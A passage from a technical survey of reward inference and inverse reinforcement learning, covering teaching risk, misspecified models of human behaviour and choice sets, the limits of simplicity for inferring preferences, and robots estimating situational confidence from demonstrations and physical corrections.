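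Proposition 1 generalises this. Whenever the teaching risk is above 0, a truly optimal policy is suboptimal under every reward that the learner can express, apart from the reward that is zero everywhere. Theorem 2 limits how bad the policy has to look. For at least one weight vector of length 1 on the learner's features, the optimal policy falls short of the best by no more than

diam μ(Π) · ‖A‖ · ρ / √(1 − ρ²)

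where ‖A‖ is the largest factor by which A stretches any vector. The last factor is about 0.1 when ρ is 0.1, and it grows without limit as ρ approaches 1.

Haug and colleagues' Proposition 1 assumes that the set of achievable feature expectations is a solid region with a smooth boundary, which is not true in finite problems. At each point of a smooth boundary, only one direction of reward makes the policy there optimal, so a learner that cannot express that direction must judge the policy suboptimal. But in a finite problem, the achievable visit frequencies form a polytope, a flat-sided shape whose corners correspond to policies that never randomise. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) use this fact in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* and also show that the polytope lies in a lower-dimensional flat space. Feature expectations are weighted sums of visit frequencies, so they form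 a polytope too.

At a corner, a range of rewards makes the same policy optimal. The corridor is therefore a counterexample to Proposition 1 in the finite case. A learner that registers the middle and the right-hand end has a teaching risk of 0.77, but the best policy is optimal under the reward "the right-hand end is good", which this learner can express. Theorem 1 does not need the smoothness assumption, so it holds for finite problems.

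Because of these corners, an error in the reward can also do no harm up to a point and then a great deal. Karwowski and colleagues measure the distance between two rewards as an angle, which is 0 exactly when the rewards rank all policies the same way. Past a critical angle, the optimal policy for the wrong reward jumps to a different corner. The team trained agents on inaccurate rewards in small simulated environments, and in 19.3% of 30,400 cases the true reward first rose and then fell as optimisation became stronger. An engineer who knows an upper limit on the angle can stop optimising before the true reward falls. Stopping early prevented the fall in every case, but lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment.

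### Choosing which feature to teach

Since demonstrations cannot reduce the teaching risk, Haug and colleagues also let the teacher add features, for example by installing another sensor on a car or directing a human learner's attention to something. If the teacher could add any feature, it could add the true reward and finish in one step. They therefore restrict the teacher to a fixed set of teachable features, because sensors cost money and people can only use features they understand.

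In each round of their algorithm, TRGREEDY, the teacher gives the learner the available feature that would lower the teaching risk most. The learner then trains a policy that matches the demonstrations in its enlarged set of features. In the corridor, a learner that starts with the middle cell would receive one of the ends first.

Haug and colleagues tested the idea in 2018 on a grid of 20 by 20 cells, divided into 100 blocks with one reward feature each and random weights. They first tested how well the teaching risk predicts performance. For every number of features from 1 to 100, they created five learners whose features were random mixtures of the original ones, and each learner imitated an optimal policy. Performance varied less as the risk fell, but many learners did well at fairly high risk, and they call the bound "overly conservative in general". Random features lower the risk slowly.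 With 75 of them, about a quarter of the squared length of w* typically remains in the kernel, so the risk is still about 0.5.

Learners with poor features also did better when the discount factor was close to 1. Later rewards then count for nearly as much as early ones, so finding one good cell eventually is enough, whereas heavier discounting requires an agent to know where the good cells are and reach them quickly.

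Another experiment used a smaller grid of 25 blocks, in which a few blocks had large rewards or penalties and the rest had rewards close to zero. In most of 100 runs, TRGREEDY first taught the feature for one of those few blocks.

In the main comparison, the teacher chose from 70 random features, and results were averaged over 100 new grids. TRGREEDY did significantly better than adding features at random. Another method did slightly better than TRGREEDY by simulating a full round of training for each candidate feature and choosing the one that led to the best performance. However, it took far longer and required the teacher to know the learner's algorithm, whereas TRGREEDY requires only the kernel of A and the true weights.

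### Using the bound in practice

Computing the risk requires the true weights w*, which is a serious obstacle. A NeurIPS reviewer of the paper by Haug and colleagues pointed out that people usually turn to IRL because they do not know w*. An engineer who only has recordings of drivers cannot compute the risk, though a teacher who already knows the reward can. The engineer could still assume how much of the reward is missing. If the missing part holds a tenth of the squared length of w*, the risk is 0.32, and the bound is about a third of the diameter even with a perfect match.

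That calculation depends on the units of the features. In the earlier example, a learner that registers delay but not cyclists has a teaching risk of 0.95 if the teacher's features measure delay in seconds and 0.05 if they measure it in minutes. The theorem holds in both cases, because the diameter and the scale of the reward also change, but the risk alone does not show how serious an omission is. *Apprenticeship Learning using Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Gradient Methods* (Neu and Szepesvári, 2012) makes a related criticism of Abbeel and Ng's algorithm, which depends on knowing the correct scales of the features.

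The theorem also assumes that the true reward is linear in the teacher's features and that the learner's features are a linear function of the teacher's. Another reviewer called this the paper's main weakness, and a third found the grid experiments unconvincing. Like Abbeel and Ng's guarantee, the bound covers only the environment where the learning took place. The learner that registers the middle and the right-hand end of the corridor behaves perfectly in that environment, but if something blocks the way to the end, it has no basis for preferring the second-best cell to the worst.

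### Later guarantees

*Learner-aware Teaching* (Tschiatschek, Ghosh and colleagues, 2019) examines the finding that optimal demonstrations can teach badly. Its learners have all the reward features but also have their own preferences, such as avoiding certain cells. In one set of simulated grids, the cells that a learner avoided lay next to the most valuable objects. The learner earned an average reward of 0.01 after demonstrations of the optimal policy and 7.20 after demonstrations adapted to its preferences. A learner without such preferences earned nearly the same reward from both kinds of teaching, 7.99 and 8.00. The teacher does not need to know the preferences in advance if it can observe the learner's behavior after each round and adjust.

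A teacher may also be unsure which feature the learner lacks. *Nonverbal Robot Feedback for Human Teachers* (2019) models a teacher who considers one possible learner that has every feature and, for each feature that could be missing, one that lacks it.

More recent guarantees mostly assume that the learner can express the true reward, and relax other assumptions. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (2025) allows for an expert whose policy the learner cannot reproduce, but assumes that the learner's class of rewards contains the true one. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lets the demonstrator act on a slightly wrong reward and adds the demonstrator's own loss to the bound, but the learner must be able to express both rewards. In *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026), the teacher chooses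 environments and types of feedback instead of features. *Non-Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Successor Feature Matching* (2024) learns the features from data, which are expected to be rich enough to express the expert's reward.

*Optimistic Task Inference for Behavior Foundation Models* (2025) includes an error term for the part of the reward that the features cannot express linearly. Its setting differs from inverse reinforcement learning, though, because a pre-trained agent must infer its task without demonstrations.

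The recent idea most similar to the teaching risk comes from research on human feedback. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) assumes that a person values a course of events as a weighted sum of features, but judges it by the features they believe are present. The feedback can leave part of the person's values undetermined, which Lang and Forré call the ambiguity. It disappears if the person's beliefs across all observations span the combinations of features that can occur in the environment. Unlike the teaching risk, this condition does not depend on combinations that cannot occur. It still requires a model of what the person believes, and Lang and Forré acknowledge that nobody has an explicit list of the features people use.

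## Telling a missing feature from a mistake, a bias or a false belief

A driver who slows down on a road that looks clear may be responding to a feature missing from the reward model. He may also have braked by mistake or from habit, believed that a cyclist was round the bend, or been forced to slow down by a slower car.

The driver in the earlier example slows in 57.5% of cases. Several different accounts of him give that same figure:

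| Explanation | Assumptions that give 57.5% |
|---|---|
| He enjoys delay | A second of delay is worth +0.30 to him |
| He cares about an omitted feature | Delay is worth −1 and passing a cyclist at speed −3, and half of the cases have a cyclist |
| He has a false belief | The weights are −1 and −3 and there are no cyclists, but he always thinks there is a 43% chance of one |
| He has fewer options than the learner assumes | Delay is worth −1, he ignores cyclists, and a slower car blocks him in 42% of cases |
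| He acts from habit | Delay is worth −1, he ignores cyclists, and in 42% of cases he brakes without weighing anything |

A learner cannot tell which of these explanations is right from how often he slows alone. The behavioural model fixes the explanation in advance, and if it excludes the right one, the error appears in another part of the model.

Suppose the designer has now listed cyclists, but the driver notices only half of them. He slows in 57.5% of cases with a cyclist and 27% of cases without one. A learner that assumes he sees every cyclist infers the correct weight for delay, −1, but gives passing a cyclist at speed a weight of −1.30 instead of the true −3. If slowing for a cyclist took two extra seconds, a car using these weights would keep its speed, although slowing is better under the driver's true reward.

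A missing feature can also make behavior look random. If delay is the only feature listed and the designer rules out a liking for delay, the best remaining fit is a weight of 0, which describes a driver who picks each option with equal probability.

### Closed cafés and late papers

Steinhardt and Evans sort such errors by whether they concern a person's actions, information or plans. In one of their examples, someone walks to a café that has already closed, and a learner that assumes she knew the opening hours infers that she wanted a walk. Someone who takes a drug widely known to be ineffective may believe it works, may have picked up the wrong pill, or may want the side effects, and each possibility implies a different preference. Even identifying the action can be difficult. If a pilot hits back at an attacker by reflex, it is debatable whether the blow reveals anything about his values.

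Their most detailed example is Alice, who has nine days to do a tedious task such as writing a paper. Doing the work gives her a reward of −1, finishing gives her a reward of R, and each day she waits reduces the reward for finishing very slightly. A fully rational person would work on the first day or never, but Alice waits until the last day.

Hyperbolic discounting, a bias that psychologists use to explain procrastination, can produce this behaviour. In its simplest form, a reward or cost t days away shrinks to 1/(1 + kt) of its value. Suppose k = 1, R = 8 and the reward arrives three days after the work. Working today is then worth −1 + 8/4 = 1 to her, while working tomorrow is worth −1/2 + 8/5 = 1.1. She makes the same comparison every morning, so she puts the work off until the last day, when waiting would bring her nothing.

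Steinhardt and Evans fitted two models to Alice's choices. The first assumed that she was optimal apart from random noise. After Alice had waited six days, this model assigned high probability to the task being worth less to her than the work. When she did the work on the ninth day, its estimate of R returned roughly to its starting point, because the model now explained her whole record as noise. The second model allowed for hyperbolic discounting and never assigned high probability to her not caring about the task. Like the first model, a robot that relies on situational confidence, its estimate of how well any reward it can represent explains a person's actions, treats a poor fit as noise.

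Accurate prediction is weaker evidence for a goal when plans are long. In the earlier example of 99 days of dull work for a goal on day 100, the theory that the person enjoys dull work scores 99%, while a theory that includes the real goal but gets two days wrong scores 98%. Steinhardt and Evans accept that it is reasonable to expect the real goal to explain finer details too, such as which parts of the work the person does with most care. But they point out that in language modelling, simple statistics of word sequences predicted text better than models built on grammatical trees. They suggest giving more weight to the predictions most closely tied to the reward, though a designer has to know which those are.

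### Errors that leave the inference sound

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which errors in a behavioural model are harmless. Let f be the learner's behavioural model, which turns a reward into a policy, and let g describe how the person really acts. A person with the true reward R* follows the policy g(R*). With unlimited data, the learner arrives at a reward R_h that satisfies

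f(R_h) = g(R*)

The error in f is harmless if R_h is equivalent to R* for every possible true reward R*. Skalse and Abate consider two standards of equivalence. The weaker requires R_h and R* to have the same optimal policies, and the stricter requires them to rank all policies the same way.

| Learner's model | Harmless errors, weaker standard | Harmless errors, stricter standard |
|---|---|---|
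| Optimality | None | No guarantee even without an error |
| Boltzmann-rationality | The person sometimes takes every action, and takes the best ones most often | A wrong value of α, the confidence in the person's competence |
| Causal entropy maximisation | A class with no simple description | A wrong weight on randomness |

In symbols, the condition for the Boltzmann-rational model under the weaker standard is that, in every state s,

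π(a|s) > 0 for every action a, and argmax_a π(a|s) = argmax_a Q*(s, a)

A driver who takes the best action 90% of the time and otherwise acts at random satisfies this condition, although he is not Boltzmann-rational. The driver who notices half of the cyclists also satisfies it, because slowing is still his more frequent choice when a cyclist is present. The learner therefore recovers the optimal policy for the roads in the recordings, but not for a road where slowing delays him by two seconds. Alice violates the condition, because on eight of the nine days she waits when working would be better.

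These theorems concern the behavioural model, not the feature list. Skalse and Abate extend them to restricted sets of rewards, such as weighted sums of given features, but assume that the true reward belongs to the set, which fails when a feature is omitted.

### How small errors grow

The 2023 theorems classify a recovered reward as either equivalent to the true one or not. In 2024 Skalse and Abate measured the size of the error with a distance d, which is 0 when two rewards rank all policies the same way and 1 when they rank them in opposite orders. Suppose the learner assumes a discount factor γ₁ and the person uses γ₂. For a model that ignores potential shaping, as all three standard models do, they prove that

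if γ₁ ≠ γ₂, no bound d(R_h, R*) ≤ ε with ε < 0.5 holds for every true reward

however close the two factors are. A distance of 0.5 is an angle of 60 degrees between the two rewards in standardised form. The only condition is that actions have some influence on what happens next. A similar theorem covers errors in the transition probabilities.

Potential shaping explains why a tiny error can matter so much. A learner that assumes a discount factor of 0.98 cannot distinguish a reward R from R + 0.98Φ(s′) − Φ(s), because both lead to the same behaviour in its model. If the person's factor is really 0.99, the added part equals

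[0.99Φ(s′) − Φ(s)] − 0.01Φ(s′)

The bracketed part does not change what the reward favours, but the last term does. Since Φ can be any function, the last term can be arbitrarily large. If Φ = 1,000 at a motorway exit, the last term adds a penalty of 10 for arriving there.

Another of their theorems concerns small errors in the observed policy. A bound on the reward error requires that rewards far apart always produce policies that are measurably different:

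if d(R₁, R₂) > ε, then f(R₁) and f(R₂) differ by more than δ

When the learner considers all rewards, no continuous behavioural model satisfies this for any ε below 1 and any δ above 0. A driver with a delay weight of −0.01 slows in 49.75% of cases and a driver with a weight of +0.01 slows in 50.25%, so a small error in the recorded frequencies can reverse the inferred preference.

These are worst cases, because the guarantee has to cover people with very faint preferences and rewards with very large shaping terms. They do not show that inference fails for a typical driver. A short feature list may help, because it usually cannot express an arbitrary Φ. Skalse and Abate suggest restricting the set of rewards for this reason, but add that the designer must then make sure the set still includes the true reward.

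### A more hopeful condition

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, also begin with a negative result. For any environment with continuous actions and any set of demonstrations, they can construct a person who differs arbitrarily little from the assumed model but causes a squared error in the inferred reward parameters of more than half the largest possible value. But the construction changes the person's behaviour only at the exact actions in the data, and real people are unlikely to differ from the model in this way.

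Their positive result uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which here is the extra log loss from predicting the person with the learner's model π̃ instead of the person's own policy π*. If θ* contains the true reward parameters and θ̃ the inferred ones, then on average over datasets

E‖θ̃ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) · E[KL(π* ‖ π̃)]

The result requires log-concavity, meaning that the logarithm of each action's probability, as a function of the reward parameters, curves downwards everywhere by at least an amount c. Roughly, once raising a parameter has made an action less likely, raising it further cannot make the action more likely again. For example, someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla does not switch to vanilla when chocolate gets better. Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation problem in which this condition fails.

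They also bound the divergence for a wrong discount factor. In the bound below, |A| is the number of actions, R_max the largest reward, γ̃ the assumed discount factor and γ* the person's:

E[KL(π* ‖ π̃)] ≤ 2|A|R_max · |γ̃ − γ*| / ((1 − γ̃)(1 − γ*))

The bound shrinks to zero as the error does, but it can be very loose. With five actions, rewards of at most 1 and discount factors of 0.90 and 0.89, it allows a divergence of about 9 nats, while guessing uniformly among the actions would give a divergence of at most 1.6 nats.

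This seems to contradict Skalse and Abate, who find no useful guarantee for a wrong discount factor. The results differ because Hong and colleagues assume that the data determine a unique reward, which excludes the shaping terms in the counterexample above. Skalse and Abate object that most real problems violate this assumption. They also object to measuring error by the distance between parameters, since two rewards can have nearly equal parameters yet rank all policies in opposite orders.

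Hong and colleagues tested their bound in three grid worlds where the agent could stop at a waypoint worth 1 or cross dangerous ground to a goal of unknown value. Moves went in an unintended direction 30% of the time. The simulated people either underestimated this risk or cared too much about immediate rewards. In both cases, when the divergence between the model and the simulated person was small, the error in the inferred value of the goal was also small.

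The researchers then used Lunar Lander, a game in which the player lands a spacecraft on a pad. The learner had to infer the pad's position. Ten people played, and the team trained a policy to imitate them. Players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. As the team mixed more of the imitation policy into the learner's model, the estimate of the pad's position improved steadily.

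These experiments give limited support to the claim that better models of people lead to better inferred rewards. In each experiment, the learner already has the right form of reward, and only one number is unknown. In the test with human players, the improved model also contained part of the policy it had to explain.

### Options the person never had

A learner also has to assume which options the person was choosing from. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys expensive peanuts in a flashy packet because she did not notice the cheaper, larger pack. A robot that assumes she considered both infers that she prefers flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

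The error enters through the denominator of the Boltzmann-rational model. For a demonstration c, chosen from a set of options C,

P(c | reward, C) = exp(β·R(c)) / Σ exp(β·R(c′)), summed over every c′ in C

where β plays the same role as α did earlier. If the robot adds an option to C that the person never considered, it counts the person's failure to choose that option as evidence against it.

Freedman and colleagues simulated this in four 20-by-20 grids, with a reward that depended on lava, reaching a goal and time taken. They drew 24 pairs of real and assumed option sets for each type of error. Regret in the table is the true reward the robot loses by assuming the wrong options, so a negative value means the error helped.

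| Assumed options compared with the real ones | Did the person have the best option? | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|
| Some missing | Yes | 0.04 |
| Some extra | Yes | −0.04 |
| Some missing, some extra | Yes | −0.001 |
| Some extra | No | 0.228 |
| Some missing, some extra | No | 2.059 |

The median regret was 0 for every type, so most errors caused no regret. The mean of 2.059 depends on a few extreme cases, the worst of which had a regret of 24.7. The mean is also imprecise, with a standard deviation of 6.4 across 24 pairs. The extreme cases arise when the best route available to the person is the worst of the routes the robot considers. If the person's route is the longest and crosses the most lava, the robot infers that the person wants long routes and lava, when the person wants to avoid both.

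In a separate grid, the simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal, as people might when they hear the word "goal". The robot also considered one route that avoided the lava but never reached the goal, which led to a regret of 0.666.

Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming that the person has too many options rather than too few, and checking this assumption with them. The check matters because assuming too many options can also lead to a wrong inference, as in their peanut example.

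### Why simplicity does not settle the matter

A learner could try to infer the behavioural model along with the reward and prefer the simplest combination that fits. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue against this. They call the rule that turns a person's reward into behaviour a planner, p, so that a person with reward R follows the policy p(R) = π. The planner contains all of the person's biases and mistakes. Their first theorem is that for every policy π and every reward R,

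there is a planner p such that p(R) = π

The proof is short because the planner p can output the policy π whatever the reward is. Behaviour alone therefore cannot rule out any reward. Observing the person in more environments need not help, because the proof holds even when the learner knows the whole policy.

Preferring simple explanations usually solves problems of this kind. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward. They then construct three absurd explanations that need hardly more code than the simplest possible one:

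- The person wants nothing and just follows π.
- The person's only reward is for doing what π prescribes, and they maximise it at every step.
- The person's only reward is for not doing what π prescribes, and they minimise it at every step.

They also show that if (p, R) explains the behaviour, so does (−p, −R), where (−p)(R) is defined as p(−R). The second pair is about as simple as the first, because it only adds two minus signs. In the driving example, it describes someone who loves passing cyclists at speed but always chooses as if he hated it.

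Armstrong and Mindermann's conclusion that simplicity favours the wrong answer also depends on their conjecture that the sensible explanation is noticeably more complex than the absurd ones. Their main argument for this conjecture is that a sensible explanation has to specify what counts as a bias, and that people's judgements about this vary between cultures and individuals, and even with the order in which questions are asked.

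This conjecture is the weakest step in the argument. The absurd explanations are built from the policy, so each needs a program for the policy plus a little more. If the shortest program for a person's policy works by combining their real goals with their real biases, the sensible explanation is the simplest. The same argument may also count against using simplicity in physics, since a law that merely lists every event could explain the history of the universe, yet physicists still rely on simplicity.

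A defender can answer that physical laws may really be separate from starting conditions, whereas a brain may contain no clear division between goals and planning. The minus-sign result also does not depend on the conjecture. It shows that the two explanations are close in length but not which is shorter, so a preference for simplicity could favour either.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that inferring goals requires assumptions about what people tend to want and what counts as reasonable behaviour, not that it is hopeless. No amount of observation can supply these assumptions, but people must share many of them, since they often agree about what others want.

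### Evidence that separates the explanations

Under modest assumptions like these, new situations can distinguish most of the explanations for why the driver slows in 57.5% of cases. The table gives the percentage of cases in which he would slow, under each explanation, on roads with a clear view and no other traffic.

| Explanation | No cyclist | Cyclist in plain view | No cyclist, slowing costs 3 seconds |
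|---|---|---|---|
| Enjoys delay | 57.5 | 57.5 | 71 |
| Cares about cyclists | 27 | 88 | 5 |
| Falsely expects hidden cyclists | 27 | 88 | 5 |
| Blocked by slower cars | 27 | 27 | 5 |
| Brakes from habit | 57.5 | 57.5 | 45 |

No reward feature can distinguish a driver who cares about cyclists from one who falsely expects them, because both have the same reward. They differ only in what was on the road in the original recordings and what they believed was there. To tell them apart, a designer needs evidence of those beliefs, such as where each driver was looking or what he had heard about the road.

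According to Hong and colleagues' summary, earlier studies suggest that such knowledge helps. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) improved the inferred reward by also learning how people believed a system would respond to their controls. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) found that if the learner knows which bias a person has, it can learn more from that person than from a perfectly rational one. Shah and colleagues (2019) tried to learn unknown biases from demonstrations across similar tasks, but concluded that this was difficult without prior knowledge.

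To infer long-term goals, the learner needs records of the same person over time. Steinhardt and Evans note that short snapshots of many people are much more common but cannot show whether two people have different plans or are at different stages of the same one. Long records can have gaps too. For example, a website may log a student's reading every evening but not the exam that the reading was for.

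The most direct way to find a missing feature is to ask people for their reasons. A driver who says "I thought there was a cyclist" names both the feature and the belief. His account is evidence, but it isn't conclusive. Armstrong and Mindermann cite studies in which people overlooked their own biases, and others in which people changed their minds about which choice was rational after hearing an argument.

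## How a robot can notice that its features do not explain a person

Before a robot can ask someone about a missing feature, it needs a sign that its feature list is wrong. Tracking uncertainty about the reward does not provide this sign, because Bayes' rule makes the probabilities of the candidate rewards sum to 1. One candidate can therefore be far more probable than the others and still explain the person's behavior badly. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) proposed that a robot also estimate whether any of its candidate rewards explains what the person did, and tested the idea on people who pushed a robot arm to correct its movements. In 2020, Bobu and colleagues extended the method to full demonstrations and called the estimate situational confidence.

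### Estimating the weights and the confidence together

Situational confidence is the parameter β of the Boltzmann-rational model, which sets how reliably a person picks the better options. Designers usually choose β in advance, but Bobu and colleagues infer it along with the feature weights θ. They work with costs, which are rewards with the sign reversed. In terms of reward, the probability P(x | θ, β) that a person demonstrates a path x is, as before, exp(β θ·Φ(x)) divided by the sum of the same quantity over every possible path. Here Φ(x) holds the path's feature totals.

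The robot holds a belief b(θ, β), which gives a probability to every pairing of weights and confidence. After each demonstration it updates them all:

b′(θ, β) = P(x | θ, β) b(θ, β) / Σ P(x | θ′, β′) b(θ′, β′), summed over every pair (θ′, β′)

If the path is one of the best available under some θ, the update favours that θ together with a high β, because a high β gives the best paths nearly all of the probability. If the path is mediocre under θ, a high β would make it almost impossible, so the probability moves to low values of β. The robot has a sign of misfit when this happens for every θ it can represent:

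for every θ, the most probable β is below ε

where ε is a threshold that the designer sets.

This test works only if every θ has the same length. The model's predictions depend on the product βθ, so they stay the same if the weights are doubled and β is halved. A low β could therefore mean only that the weights were large. To prevent this, Bobu and colleagues give every θ a length of 1.

The driver who slows for cyclists has true weights of −1 per second of delay and −3 per cyclist passed at speed. These weights have a length of √10, so a learner with both features finds β = 3.16. A learner with only the delay feature has just two candidates of length 1, a driver who likes delay and a driver who dislikes it. The best-fitting β is 0.30 for the driver who likes delay and 0 for the one who dislikes it. Confidence is low under both candidates, at no more than about a tenth of what it would be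 with both features.

The size of β also depends on the units of the features. If the designer records delay in minutes, the two learners estimate β at about 60 and 18, and the gap looks much smaller. No single value of ε works for every problem, and Bobu and colleagues suggest setting it using a few simulated paths.

### Asking, ignoring or learning less

The right response to low confidence depends on what the robot is doing. If it is carrying an object with a person, it can stop and ask what the person wants. If it is doing its own task and the person occasionally steps in, it can ignore an input it cannot explain and continue.

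A robot can also learn less from such an input, and does so automatically if it plans for the average reward under its updated belief. When β is 0, every path is equally probable whatever the weights are, so a demonstration that puts all the probability on β = 0 does not change the robot's belief about the weights. At the other extreme, if one θ explains the demonstration perfectly and the others do not, the robot adopts that θ. In a variant of this planner, each candidate reward is weighted by its β, so the robot prioritizes the parts of the task it is most certain about.

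A robot that ignores an input or learns less from it avoids drawing a false conclusion, but it still does not give the person what they wanted.

### Twelve people carrying a cup

For the demonstrations, Bobu and colleagues recruited 12 people, who guided a robot arm with seven joints by hand. They moved a cup of coffee from a cupboard shelf to just above a table, passing a laptop on the way. The robot's list had three features:

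- efficiency, measured by the squared speed of the movement
- distance from the table, added up along the whole path
- closeness to the laptop, which counted only within a fixed radius

No computer can sum over every possible path, so the researchers used a sample of 1,500 paths. They also limited the robot to 19 weight vectors and nine values of β between 0.01 and 100. The participants had demonstrated several goals before the researchers chose the robot's features, and those features could express only some of the goals.

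| Goal | Feature on the list? | Result from single demonstrations | Result from all 12 together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the cup away from the laptop | Yes | High confidence in the right weights for 10 of 12 | Right weights, fairly high confidence |
| Keep the cup away from your body | No | Low confidence under all weights | Even lower confidence |
| The same, from another starting position | No | High confidence in "avoid the laptop" for paths that also avoided it, low for the others | Low confidence, slightly higher for "avoid the laptop" |
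| Keep the cup close to the table | Yes | Several weightings favoured, no clear winner | Right weights, fairly high confidence |

The first two goals gave the results the researchers predicted, but the laptop demonstrations show how sensitive β is to careless behaviour. Although the features were right in both cases, the most probable β was 100 (the highest value available) for one good demonstration and about 1 for all 12 together. Bobu and colleagues attribute the drop to two people who came too close to the laptop.

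When the robot started from another position, distance from the laptop could stand in for distance from the person. Some people who were protecting their clothes from the coffee also happened to keep well clear of the laptop, and the robot confidently concluded that the laptop was what mattered. Others took the shortest path that avoided their body and ignored the laptop, and the robot had low confidence in every explanation of what they did. Bobu and colleagues call this a limitation but consider the robot's inferences reasonable, because it can still do the task using another feature. That is true only while the laptop stays where it is. If someone moved it to the far end of the table, a robot that had learned to avoid it could carry hot coffee right past the person.

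The table goal failed in a different way. Because the feature adds up the cup's distance from the table at every point, the best path drops straight down to the table and then runs just above it. Most people lowered the cup gradually, which looks smoother and more natural, so their demonstrations seemed noisy even though the robot had a feature for the quantity they were told to control.

With all 12 demonstrations, the robot settled on the intended weights, and Bobu and colleagues count this as a case where more data helped. But a robot that maximised this reward would make the sudden drop that most of the demonstrators avoided. The feature has the wrong functional form for what people meant by "close to the table", and the robot cannot detect this from its fairly high confidence in the feature's weight.

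### Judging a push by its effort

When a person pushes a moving robot, it has to respond almost at once, and updating the whole belief b(θ, β) takes too long. Earlier methods used a simple rule. The robot works out the path x_D that it would follow if it gave way to the push, compares it with its planned path x_R, and moves the weights towards whatever features have increased:

θ′ = θ + α(Φ(x_D) − Φ(x_R))

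where α is the size of the step. Suppose that a person pushes the arm away from their body, and the push happens to lower the arm as well. If the robot has a feature for distance from the table but none for distance from people, this rule teaches it to carry things lower.

Bobu and colleagues detect such cases from the effort that the person put in. Someone who wants the cup lower can push straight down. A mostly sideways push that lowers the cup a little wastes most of its force, if lowering the cup was the aim. Let u be the actual push and u* the smallest push that would have produced the same values of the listed features. The model assumes that people prefer less effort, which makes the probability of u proportional to

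β^(k/2) · exp(−β(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²))

where k is the number of dimensions in which a person can push and ‖u‖² is the squared size of the push. The value of β that makes the actual push most probable is

β̂ = k / (2(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²))

For example, suppose a robot has seven joints, so k = 7, and a person gives it a push with a squared size of 10. If the smallest push that would have been enough has a squared size of 9, β̂ is 3.5 and the person was efficient. If the smallest has a squared size of 2, β̂ is 0.44 and the person was probably trying to change something else.

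To turn β̂ into a decision, the researchers collected pushes for which they knew whether the robot had the relevant feature. They fitted one distribution of β̂ to the pushes that the list could explain and another to those it could not. From these, the robot estimates the probability q that its features explain a new push, and the learning rule becomes

θ′ = θ + αq(Φ(x_D) − Φ(x_R))

If q is 1, this is the earlier rule, and if q is 0, the weights stay as they are.

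### Tests with physical corrections

The pushes for those distributions came from 12 people. Bobu and colleagues asked each person to correct one thing about the arm's movement, either its distance from the table, its distance from the person or the angle of the cup. The robot did not learn anything at this stage. Afterwards, the researchers calculated what β̂ would have been if the robot had known only some of the features, so the same push could count as explained or unexplained depending on which features those were.

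The estimates were significantly higher when the robot had the relevant feature (F(1,521) = 9.91, p = 0.0017). Unexplained pushes gave values close to 0, while explained ones varied widely because some people push more efficiently than others. The averages clearly differ, but a single push can be hard to classify. The F value implies that having the right feature accounts for only about 2% of the variation in β̂ after allowing for differences between participants, though this figure is rough because the estimates are far from normally distributed. The unexplained pushes also changed the listed features noticeably, so a robot that learned from every push would have learned something false from them.

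The researchers then ran a study in which the robot did learn. Another 12 people taught it with both the earlier rule and the new one, in random order and without knowing how either worked. In two tasks the robot carried a cup too high above the table, and in two others it held the cup at the wrong angle. For each fault, the robot had the relevant feature in one task and lacked it in the other. Participants saw the desired movement first, so they all taught the same goal. When the feature was missing, they also had to correct any unwanted changes the robot made.

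The main measure was regret, defined as the difference between the feature totals of the robot's path and those of the desired path. Regret was significantly lower with the new rule when the feature was missing (p = 0.001), with no detectable difference when it was present (p = 0.9991). With 12 participants, this does not prove that the new rule never raises regret when the feature is present, but there was no sign that it does. Bobu and colleagues also measured the total distance the weights moved during learning, since a long distance suggests that the robot kept revising its estimate. This distance was shorter with the new rule when the feature was missing (p = 0.0025), again with no detectable difference when it was present.

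In a survey, participants reported less unintended learning with the new rule (F(1,7) = 9.15, p = 0.0046). The questions covered, for example, whether they had to undo their own corrections. An F value of 9.15 with those degrees of freedom gives a p-value of about 0.02, so one of the reported figures seems to be wrong, but the result is significant either way. The survey detected no difference in how well the robot seemed to complete the task or understand what people wanted.

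Bobu and colleagues tested the method under favourable conditions. The missing features were distance from the table and the angle of the cup, and the researchers had already used pushes about both to fit the distributions of β̂. Pushes about a new kind of missing feature might look different. The method also has a noise setting. If it is very high or very low, the robot learns fully from every push, and the researchers had no automatic way to find a good value.

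### What low confidence leaves open

Low confidence does not show which feature is missing. The 2018 paper treats finding that feature as the next problem to solve, because a robot should ideally add it to its list.

Low confidence also does not prove that a feature is missing. A second driver might have the same priorities as the one who slows for cyclists but be a tenth as consistent, slowing in 55% of cases with a cyclist and 48% of cases without one. A learner with the right features would find β = 0.32 for him, almost the same as the 0.30 that the delay-only learner found for the consistent driver. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot distinguish a wrong feature list from a wrong behavioural model. A systematic bias, such as Alice's procrastination, can also lower β when the feature list is complete.

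Confidence can be high even when the feature list is wrong, because a feature that closely tracks the missing one hides the error. In the cyclist example, if street width always coincides with cyclists, it gives β = 3.16, the same value as the true feature. If the two agree in 90% of cases, β is still 2.33.

Longer feature lists make this kind of failure more likely. Suppose the learner has 12 recorded choices, and each irrelevant yes-or-no feature on its list is as random as a coin toss. Each such feature has a 1.9% chance of matching the presence of a cyclist in at least 10 of the 12 cases. The chance that at least one does is 6% with three such features and 62% with 50. Designers who add features to avoid omissions therefore make any remaining omission harder to detect.

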